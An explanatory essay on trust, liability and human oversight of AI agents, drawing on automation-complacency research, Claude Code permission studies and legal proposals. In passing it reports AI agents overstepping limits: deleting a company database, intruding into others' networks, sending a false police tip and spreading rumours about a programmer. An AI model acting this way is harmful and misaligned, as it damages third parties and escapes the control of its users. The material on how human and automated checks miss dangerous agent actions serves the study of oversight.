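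Another California law, passed in 2024, covers driverless cars that break traffic rules. In September 2025, before it took effect, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because nobody was driving. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the car's manufacturer. The law attaches no fine to the notice, so its effect depends largely on what the state's motor vehicle department does with it. When drivers tried to blame cruise control, courts held the person at the wheel responsible, which they cannot do when a car has no driver.

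In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. In a lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion, a court would then have to decide whether OpenAI's limits were reasonable. According to Stanciuc, Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, so OpenAI's precautions would not be a defence.

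Trahan's bill answers Matthias's fairness objection in a way the other bill doesn't, because a developer can pay for harm as a cost of doing business without anyone deciding that it deserves blame. But this could be hard on a developer whose customer gave an agent far too much access, unless the final law let the developer recover some of the money from the customer. Both bills were still proposals in October 2026, and they will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

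### Faster than the railways?

Officials responded quickly to the incidents of 2026. Ferguson gave his speech 66 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Within twelve weeks of the disclosure, there had also been an FTC investigation, a Senate hearing and two proposals for new liability laws. Hours after Anthropic revealed the false police tip on 9 October, a White House task force warned AI companies that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

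But Victorian politicians also asked questions quickly. A member of Parliament asked about bereaved families' rights 59 days after the Sonning railway crash, and the law that replaced the deodand with a right to sue came more than four and a half years after the crash. A fair comparison would therefore use the date a new American liability law takes effect, and by October 2026 Congress had not passed one.

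Some responses have been faster. *Moffatt* took about fifteen months from the chatbot's bad advice to the ruling, because the tribunal could apply an existing rule. Assembly Bill 316 was in force before the PocketOS deletion and the July intrusion. By comparison, Britain began installing Horizon in 1999 and did not overturn most of the remaining convictions until 2024. The difference may be due more to who held the evidence than to the kind of machine. The Post Office spent years denying that Horizon was at fault, while OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their own incidents. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

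## How does trust in an automated system change with use and after failures?

The furniture maker, whose agent has paid the timber merchant twice, must decide whether to let it pay the next bill. That is a question of trust, which Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is actually using the system. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, for example because there is no time to switch it on.

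Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted their automated navigation system too much. It malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them because they trusted the controllers too little. Lee and See add that trust should be specific and follow the reliability of each function, not only of the system as a whole. For example, a bookkeeper could be right to trust the invoice agent with ordinary bills but not with reminders.

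### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the agent has paid n bills and the bookkeeper has seen no mistakes. Let p be the probability that it gets any one payment wrong. Before the first payment, the bookkeeper has no idea what p is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If p stays the same and the payments are independent, the chance of n clean payments is (1 − p)ⁿ. Weighting each possible p by that chance gives the probability that the next payment fails:

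∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. After 198 clean payments, the bookkeeper should expect the next one to fail with probability 1/200, or 0.5%.

The general formula for the estimate is (failures + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of payments, so if payment 199 goes wrong, the estimate becomes 2/201, or about 1%. One failure roughly doubles the estimate, and it takes another 199 clean payments to bring it back to 0.5%, so it is reasonable to lose some trust after a single mistake, even after a long clean record.

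The uniform prior is crude because it implies that a brand-new agent will get half its payments wrong. But assuming that the future will resemble the past causes larger problems.

If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the bookkeeper has to judge how much the old model's 198 payments indicate about the new one. If the bookkeeper counts them as equivalent to only 48 payments by the new model, the estimate rises to 1/50, or 2%.

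The work may also get harder. Suppose that 190 of the clean payments were for ordinary bills and eight for reminders. Calculated separately, the failure rate is about 0.5% for ordinary bills but 10% for reminders. If the firm starts sending the agent mostly reminders, the overall figure of 0.5% will be far too low.

Finally, a rare failure may be very expensive. If each mistake costs £4,000, a 0.5% failure rate costs an average of £20 per payment. A mistake that empties a £400,000 account would cost an average of £40 per payment even if it happened only once in 10,000 payments. The clean record barely helps to estimate such a risk, because an agent that makes this mistake once in 1,000 payments has an 82% chance of completing 198 without it, and one that makes it once in 10,000 has a 98% chance.

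A clean record also includes any mistakes that nobody noticed, so its value depends on how closely people check.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

People often lose more trust than the evidence justifies. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between human forecasts and those of a more accurate statistical model. In the first, 361 people used application details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well business school students had done. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw how they had done, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

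People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.0 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves, although those mistakes were larger than the model's. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and their own, and the model did better than 83% of them. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen its forecasts, though in one study the difference was not statistically significant.

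Some of this loss of confidence was justified. In the largest study, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only about six right. People who had watched it work expected about 15. Their trust in the model was better calibrated, yet they made a worse choice of forecaster, because the human forecasters placed only about two states correctly. A furniture maker who takes the agent off invoices after one double payment could make the same mistake if the bookkeeper makes double payments more often than the agent does.

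These models were also wrong most of the time. In the first study, fewer than one in five of the model's forecasts came within five percentiles of the student's true result. An agent with one failure in 199 payments might keep more of its users' trust. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* supports this with experiments in which the aversion disappeared as the AI's errors became smaller. Giving users some control also helps. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same three researchers report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. 2021 work by Berger and colleagues suggests that people do not penalise an algorithm more heavily than a human adviser if the algorithm can learn.

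People seem to lose less trust in a system when its errors are small, when they have some control over it, and when it can learn. It is less clear whether trust returns with time, because Dietvorst and colleagues tested people in a single session, whereas the bookkeeper would see the agent work again the next morning. Some evidence suggests that trust can also fall gradually. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that trust in virtual agents tends to start high and then decline, and that human-like features can raise expectations too far.

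### When one system fails, do people trust the others less?

The furniture maker may hear about another firm's agent failing before its own does. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, of how far people generalise from such news. In one, people read that a disabled woman in Arkansas had her home care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, either by an algorithm or by a person. Each group then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to miscalculate benefits in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.3 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person. People who worked or had trained in technology showed a similar gap.

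Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing algorithms as more alike than humans are. In another study, participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this kind of work at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for people doing it. The extra distrust disappeared when the researchers told participants that the states' algorithms were trained by different contractors and had little in common. It also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help.

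The loss of trust may also discourage people from using a service. Parents who read about an algorithm's errors in a welfare programme said they would be less likely to apply for its benefits, if they needed them, than parents who read about a person's errors, though nobody in the study was actually applying.

Longoni and colleagues call this overgeneralising, which is fair for state algorithms built by different contractors. Generalising is less clearly a mistake with AI agents, because agents with different brand names may run on the same model. The furniture maker has good reason to worry if a rival's agent empties the rival's bank account and both companies' agents use the same model. The failure reveals much less about the furniture maker's own risk if it happened because the rival gave its agent more access. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a journalist reports only that "an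 AI agent" did it.

### Fear of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-documented current example of how public trust responds to use and failures. The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in one. *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* reported that the share who said yes rose from 63% in 2018 to 71% in 2019. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* gives 55% for 2022, 68% for 2023 and 66% for 2024, and KQAK's *AAA: Drivers Still Wary of Self-Driving Cars* gives 61% for 2025.

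Fear of self-driving cars has not fallen steadily as the technology has aged. AAA linked the high figure in 2019 to crashes such as the one that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. That crash involved an Uber test car, but the survey asked about self-driving cars in general, so people may have generalised from one company's failure to the rest. The share who would trust a self-driving car fell from 15% in 2022 to 9% in 2024 and then rose to 13%. Smaller changes could be noise, since the 2025 survey had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*.

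Most respondents were judging a machine they had never used. Batur and Pendyala (2026) surveyed 8,567 people and report that only about one in fourteen American adults had ridden in a driverless car by early 2026. The AAA figures therefore reflect the cars' reputation more than familiarity with them. An official quoted in AAA's *For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern* expects some of the fear to subside once people have personal experience. Researchers could test this by surveying people in cities such as Phoenix and San Francisco, where the cars already carry passengers, before and after their first ride. Comparing those cities with others would not be enough, because companies may choose to launch where people already like the idea.

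Waymo, the largest American operator, has a much better safety record than this level of fear suggests. In the company's own analyses, which cover many millions of driverless miles, its cars were involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But a good average can hide a particular weakness, as it did with the agent's reminders.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a stretch of Route 101 in California that was closed for construction (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, *California bans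 Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site.

The ban illustrates specific trust, because it covered freeways but not the company's service on city streets. It also applied to every Waymo car, although only a few had caused problems. Generalising from a few cars to the fleet makes sense here because cars that share software are likely to share its faults, whereas no state would ban all human drivers from freeways because three of them had ignored a closure. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo itself stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where the order did not apply. Safety problems had now led the company to halt freeway rides in California twice in 2026.

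### Does use build trust, or do trusting people use more?

People who use automation often trust it more. Lee and See cite a 1996 study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Insurance Journal reported that in AAA's 2019 survey, drivers who used features such as lane-keeping were 68% more likely to trust semi-autonomous cars. Neither result shows that use builds trust. Pilots have training that students lack, and drivers who distrust automation may avoid buying cars with lane-keeping or switch the feature off.

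Polls about AI have the same problem, because distrustful people may avoid chatbots or give up after a bad answer. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys mainly from the United States and Britain and found that use and awareness of AI had risen steadily. The evidence was mixed on whether people felt more positive or negative about AI and how those feelings were changing. People who understood AI better were often more optimistic, but could also be more worried about certain risks. The review also found few high-quality studies that track opinion over time.

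An experiment can avoid the problem by choosing at random who uses the technology. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes one by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv. They hired more than 1,500 American workers online and chose at random whether an algorithm or a human manager assigned each worker's tasks. Workers assigned tasks by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort. But when the researchers surveyed them again days later, their support for using AI in government decisions had not changed, whether or not the algorithm had given them the task they wanted. Reading experts' comments about AI did shift their views, even when the comments contradicted what they already thought.

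So personal experience changed how people worked with this algorithm but not what they thought of AI in government, while information did change their opinions. This fits the AAA surveys, in which fear rose after well-publicised crashes among people who had mostly never been in a driverless car. But the experiment involved only a single short task, and the researchers asked about AI in policing and welfare, not about trust in the algorithm people had used. The results therefore give little idea of how a bookkeeper would feel about an invoice agent after using it for a year.

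### Bad character or a fault to be fixed?

Two bookkeepers could see the same double payment and draw different conclusions. One who thinks the agent is careless may expect it to be careless with contracts and payroll too, and may doubt that a software update will fix this. The other, who thinks it fails to match reminders to earlier bills, will worry about reminders until the developer fixes the problem. People who see the machine as an agent might be more inclined to the first view, so they would lose more trust in it after a single failure.

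This is conjecture, because neither Dietvorst's team nor Longoni's varied whether people saw the machine as an agent. The closest evidence is a study in which Longoni's team asked 502 people whether the algorithm or person had done the task for internal or external reasons. The answers did not explain why people expected another algorithm to fail. But the questions were about motives for doing the work, and a well-motivated person can still be careless.

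The opposite is also plausible. Participants in Dietvorst's studies thought human forecasters were better than the model at learning from mistakes, which may be one reason people forgive humans more readily than machines. An AI agent that apologises and promises to do better might earn the same forgiveness, whether or not it has learned anything. The metaphor survey found a link between how human-like people imagined AI to be and how much they trusted it, but it did not test whether that trust survives a failure.

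With AI agents, it is sometimes reasonable to treat a failure as a sign of the agent's character. Anthropic first blamed its models' intrusions on a misconfigured network, which someone could fix in one place, but later blamed "recklessness" in the models, a tendency that could appear in other tasks. The furniture maker could look for such a tendency by giving the repaired agent invented bills with different problems, such as a wrong currency or a supplier that does not exist. If the agent pays them without asking anyone, it is still not safe to trust with the bank account, even if it now handles reminders correctly.

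## Do people keep checking AI agents once they are used to them?

Suppose the repaired agent passes these tests and goes back to paying bills, and the bookkeeper has to approve each payment. In the first week the bookkeeper opens every bill. By the sixth month the agent has been right hundreds of times, and the bookkeeper presses "approve" as part of the morning routine. Stopping the next double payment depends on vigilance, the sustained attention needed to catch rare errors. Psychologists have studied lapses in vigilance since the 1940s.

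### Watching for rare events

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed signals late in a watch. In experiments published in 1948, he had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in regular steps. Their only task was to press a key when the pointer occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in the rest of the two-hour session.

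Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think continuous watching is hard work that uses up attention, while others think it is so dull that the mind wanders. People may also learn how rare the signal is and want stronger evidence before they report one. A rest would help with the first two problems but not the third, because a bookkeeper who has learned that 199 payments in 200 are correct will still know this after a break.

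Automation complacency can arise even when the watcher is not tired. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports a test of 24 adults on a simple flight simulation. Participants kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand while a computer watched four gauges and corrected faults. Each gauge went wrong four times every ten minutes, making 16 faults in all, and participants had to catch any the computer missed. For some participants, the computer corrected the same number of faults in every ten-minute period, either 14 or 9. For the others, it switched between 14 and 9 from one period to the next.

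The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. In each of the eleven later periods, the people with the steady computer caught significantly fewer of its failures. The other group was catching more than 80% after the fourth period. Among people with a steady computer, those who had seven failures to catch in each period did no better than those who had two, so the rarity of failures doesn't explain the result. The researchers thought that people form a view of a machine early and stop revising it if the machine keeps behaving the same way. When the computer stopped correcting faults altogether for the last 20 minutes, the people with the steady computer improved but still did worse than the other group.

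Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments and found that the difference emerged after about 20 minutes and vanished when the gauges were the only task. People then caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. Competing work therefore caused the complacency. In the 1992 account, the researchers had also told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, so some of the neglect came from following instructions. But a furniture maker who buys an agent to free the bookkeeper for other work gives much the same instruction.

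Experience and training offer limited protection against relying too much on machines. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking it. But in a 2008 experiment by Manzey and two colleagues, people who had experienced rare machine failures during training checked the machine's advice more thoroughly afterwards, though not thoroughly enough to remove the risk.

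Checking less can also be sensible. Suppose a check costs £1 of the bookkeeper's time and catches 40% of double payments, and each double payment costs £4,000. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than one payment in 1,600 is a double payment. By the formula for a clean record, the estimated risk falls to that level after about 1,600 payments without a mistake, and checking less would then reflect calibrated trust. But a clean record is weak evidence if the bookkeeper has already stopped looking at the bills.

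### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default it asked for permission before each action, but users could turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

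Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This could be an improvement, because people who don't have to approve every harmless command can give more attention to the few that matter.

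The same figures could also mean that people check less. A user who approves each step can refuse a bad one, so some of the extra interruptions may be the same objections made later. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these interruptions may have prevented damage, but most of the common reasons concern getting the work done.

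Counting interruptions per turn could also hide a decline in interruptions per action. Suppose a new user's turns contain 10 actions each and an experienced user's contain 30. A new user who interrupts 5% of turns would interrupt once every 200 actions, while an experienced user who interrupts 9% would do so once every 333. These turn lengths are invented, and Anthropic's study does not break down turn length by experience.

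Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it. The agent was changing too. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because they were less watchful or because there was less to correct.

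Deciding between the two interpretations requires knowing what share of harmful actions users catch at each level of experience, which the study doesn't report. Interruptions alone can't show this, because users don't interrupt actions they fail to notice. Researchers would have to plant harmful actions, or audit a sample of sessions afterwards for ones that users missed. They would also need to record whether users acted in time. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took about nine seconds, which leaves little time to intervene for a user who is watching and even less for one who is answering e-mail.

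### Reviewing everything or reviewing the right things

A simple formula shows why reviewing fewer actions could catch more harm:

caught = N × p × r × d

Here N is the number of actions, p is the share of them that are harmful, r is the share of the harmful actions that someone reviews, and d is the chance that the reviewer notices the harm. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 are harmful, so p is 0.001. With invented values for r and d, three ways of checking give these results:

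| What the reviewer looks at | r | d | Harmful actions caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every action | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4 |
| A well-chosen part | 0.7 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| A random tenth | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The well-chosen part leaves out three of the harmful actions, but the reviewer notices so many more of the rest that the total caught rises. With these values of d, selective review is better as long as the selection contains more than 44% of the harmful actions (0.4 ÷ 0.9). A random tenth would contain far fewer. If experienced Claude Code users are supervising better, and not merely checking less, their d has risen enough to more than make up for their lower r.

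### How often people notice

For permission requests, d may be much lower than 0.4. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. At that rate, someone who reviewed all 10,000 actions would catch one or two of the 10 harmful ones.

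The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This looks like growing complacency, though each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. It also covers only a single session, so it can't show what happens to someone who has used an agent for a year.

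An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it let through, so adding a person to the check would have raised the total to 943. Willison points out that the check alone still misses 11%.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to present human review unfavourably. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have cared less than a developer at work. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier jobs.

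In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is little evidence of how carefully people check them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work. They may reject plans more often because a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, or because they see far fewer plans.

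If d for permission requests is as low as 13.6%, experienced users who turn them off lose little protection. Watching the agent instead would protect them better if it let them stop more than about one harmful action in seven. The February study does not report what share they stop.

### Does asking less often make people look harder?

The example of selective review assumes that people notice more when they have less to review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) partly tests this assumption. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were needed for its tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or adding travel insurance to a booking.

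One group approved or refused every action, and blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. For a second group, a language model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Yet these participants blocked only 53.9% of the seven. In the formula, r was 1 for both groups, and d did not rise when people had fewer requests to consider.

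A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind, participants could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the agent asked about. This group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions overall, the lowest share of the three groups, although its members felt no less in control than the others. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this.

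People who approve an excessive action have not always failed to notice it. Most participants in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many people would welcome. Participants may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers because excessive actions were far more common than real errors usually are, and because the session took about 11 minutes. In longer use, with rarer errors, choosing well which actions people review might still help them stay alert. The experiment shows only that choosing the right actions for review does not guarantee that people will refuse the bad ones.

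Giving reviewers more information doesn't guarantee better checking. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people trusted and accepted a language model's answers more, and detected fewer of its errors, when they had the model's explanations than when they had only the source document. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

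### Does experience with agents help?

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 people with different amounts of experience as they completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed, and the instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%).

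More skilled programmers fixed more of the defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. With 36 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but its results don't support the idea that people who use agents a lot become good at catching their mistakes. Similarly, a bookkeeper who knows how suppliers number their bills may catch more double payments than one who has just used the agent for longer.

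People were also poor judges of their own checking. When they missed a defect, they usually rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one person described how they stopped checking: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Visible failures made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. In one task in each round, the agent's code failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only one of 11 that came after an intervening task with correct code. These numbers are tiny. Some defects were also much easier to spot than others, though the difference remained after the researchers accounted for this. The result fits the flight simulation, in which people stayed alert to a computer whose performance kept changing.

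Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second. Between the halves, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had actually performed. This feedback may explain the improvement, but so could practice with the tasks. If the feedback was responsible, experience helps when people learn which errors they missed, and they often don't learn this from ordinary use of an agent.

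### A colleague or a tool?

Some companies now describe their AI agents as employees. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. They illustrate the practice with an imaginary agent called Heath Ledger, which handles a firm's invoices. It has a job title and monthly performance reviews, but a human manager must approve its payments. Apart from the title and the reviews, it is much like the furniture maker's agent.

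The researchers then tested whether the label affects checking. They gave managers five job descriptions or budget documents with errors and said the drafts came from an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. The drafts were the same in every case. According to the magazine SUCCESS, managers had 20 minutes to review as many documents as they could, and the researchers counted 813 responses as reliable.

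Among all the managers, the labels made no statistically significant difference to any of the main results. But managers whose organisation charts already included AI agents caught fewer errors when the AI was labelled an "AI employee" than when it was labelled an "AI tool", a drop of 7 percentage points from roughly 44% to 37%. With the "AI employee" label, they also assigned about 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI. Unlike the blame experiments, this one found both a shift in responsibility and worse checking by the people doing the work.

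The result is still uncertain. If 23% of the reliable responses came from organisations with AI on their charts, there were only about 60 such managers for each label. Those organisations were more often large firms or in technology and finance, and their managers were more enthusiastic about AI. The researchers assigned the labels at random but could not assign managers to organisations, so something other than the chart may have made the label matter. These managers may also have been more used to AI, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that familiarity from the effect of how their employers described AI.

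People do not become careless just because they see a document's author as an agent. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports that managers checked most carefully when they thought a human had done the work. If they had treated the AI employee as they would a person, they should have caught more errors than with the AI tool. They may have given it a colleague's share of the responsibility but read its draft less suspiciously than they would a colleague's. One manager told the researchers that when an agent named Kevin makes an error, people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

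The managers who caught fewer errors did ask for additional review more often. In organisations that list AI on their organisation charts, the "AI employee" label raised these requests by 22 percentage points, from about half of cases to nearly three-quarters. A second reviewer might catch errors the first one missed, or might assume that the first had already checked for them.

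## What keeps responsibility and checking in place once AI agents are routine?

The furniture maker can't count on the bookkeeper to stay alert through thousands of correct payments, and if a bad one gets through, the bookkeeper is the easiest person to blame. Some remedies settle who is responsible for an agent, and others help people or software catch its mistakes. Most come from work with older machines, and researchers have tested few of them on AI agents.

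### Deciding in advance who answers

Britain has done this for self-driving cars. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can be used as self-driving only if the government has authorised it and a company has taken responsibility for how it drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding, but must take over when the car alerts them to. This immunity would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, because it covers only authorised systems and Uber's was still experimental.

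Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) applies lessons from the Act to AI agents. The comparison is limited because a regulator can test a car on the one task it performs, but an agent's tasks may change from paying bills one month to negotiating contracts the next. The full scheme is also not yet in force, so nobody knows how well it will work for cars.

A contract can do something similar without a new law. The developer could agree to repay duplicate payments if the furniture maker leaves the default checks on, and the furniture maker could accept the loss if it turns them off. But the developer usually writes the contract and can disclaim nearly all liability, and the timber merchant isn't a party to it.

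*Acting with AI* (2026) would instead have courts look at how the person and the agent worked together. They would distinguish using the agent as a tool from planning jointly with it, and both from cases where the agent drifts away from what the person asked. This is more flexible than a fixed rule, but people might learn who answers for an agent only after a lawsuit. California's AB 316 removes one excuse but does not specify who must pay, and *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that essential gaps remain, especially for developers.

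### Pomeranians and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, has worked with Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph on a way to sort AI agents as the law has sorted animals. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock sorts agents by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how firmly they are tied to someone who controls them and can be sued.

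| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear owner | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Pit bull: a military AI system |
| No clear owner | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Weinstock's historical model is the Charter of the Forest, an English law usually dated to 1217. In certain royal forests, it required owners to have three claws cut from a forefoot of each dog, which made it harder for the dogs to chase deer. Inspectors came every three years, and the owner of an uncut dog paid three shillings whether or not it had touched a deer. So the law limited what the animal could do and held the owner responsible before any harm occurred.

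The Future of Life Institute explains that later common law made the keeper of a dangerous wild animal pay for any harm it did, even if it had always been tame. Owners of domestic animals generally had to pay only if they knew the animal was dangerous. Legal scholars, including Lior (2020) in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, had already applied this distinction to AI. If an agent with bank access were treated like a wild animal, the furniture maker might have to pay for any harm it did, however good its record.

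Holding a keeper responsible for an agent, as for an animal, works only if the agent has a keeper. Weinstock worries about agents that take orders from other agents through thousands of layers, until nobody can trace them to a person, and about agents that keep running after everyone has forgotten them. One proposed remedy is a digital "dog collar" that identifies an agent's owner, so that a bank's website could turn away any agent without a collar.

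Tagging an agent with its owner's identity, like a dog's collar, would have helped little with the best-known incidents of 2026, because everyone soon knew whose agent it was and argued about fault instead. An agent's risk category can also change. An invoice agent moves from low risk to high risk on the day it gets access to the bank account, and someone has to notice. Not every court will accept the comparison with animals, either. In Atlanta in 1907, lawyers likened a car to a ferocious animal, and the court rejected the argument.

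### Keeping records

Whoever is responsible, someone has to find out what the agent was told and allowed to do. Advice published by INFORMS (2026), a society for operations researchers, is to keep an up-to-date inventory of every agent, with its permissions, the tools it can use and the ways it can fail. The consultancy Bain would add each agent's owner and the models it may run on. After the double payment, the most useful entries would be the instruction to pay suppliers on time and the date a manager exempted small payments from a second check.

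The Horizon scandal is the best argument for such records, but it also shows their main weakness. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence that could have cleared the subpostmasters. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and generally requires organisations that use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. That minimum might be too short for someone like Seema Misra, who waited more than ten years for the courts to quash her conviction.

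Somebody also has to read the logs. Anthropic discovered its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police 72 days after the model sent it. A log is better evidence if the agent can't write to it. For example, the bank's list of payments would show both transfers to the timber merchant even if the agent had entered only one in the ledger.

### Naming one accountable person

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked a panel of AI experts whether "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 72% of the 29 who answered agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, warned that talk of agents "deciding" things helps companies and governments avoid blame. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations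 University strongly disagreed with the statement, arguing that such governance doesn't necessarily fail.

The 72% is 21 people, whom the organisers chose. The statement is also ambiguous, because someone could think that agents really make decisions and still think that a firm should answer for them. The figure is better evidence that many specialists distrust the phrase than that a particular kind of policy will fail.

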